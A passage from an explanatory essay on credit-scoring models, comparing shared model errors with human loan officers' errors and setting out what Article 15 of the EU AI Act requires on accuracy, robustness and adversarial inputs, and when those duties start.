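The ten-bank example exaggerates the contrast, since human errors are not independent. Loan officers share training, rules and prejudices, and a group that most of them distrust could be refused everywhere without any model. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a model's uniform errors may also be easier to challenge in court. It cites *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* as a contrast. In that 2011 case, the US Supreme Court refused to let women sue as a group over pay and promotion, partly because they had not shown a common direction in many managers' separate decisions. A bank can also correct a shared model once for everybody, if someone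 notices the error.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Union's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, as Niewzwaag and colleagues note. The category covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but not companies, with an exception for fraud detection. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

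"Consistently" has a narrower meaning here than in the debate about models and people. It refers to the system's level of performance over time, not to whether Ana gets the same decision twice or the same decision as someone like her. A bank could replace its model with an equally accurate and robust one, reversing thousands of individual decisions, without obviously breaching this sentence.

Other parts of the article come closer to requiring local stability. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would plausibly include a credit bureau's mistake. Providers must also take measures "where appropriate" against adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or maximum flip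 rate. It is unclear whether Ben's missing $66 would count as an adversarial example, because he designed the input to cause a mistake but exploited the bank's failure to check his debts.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For credit scoring, they will now start on 2 December 2027.
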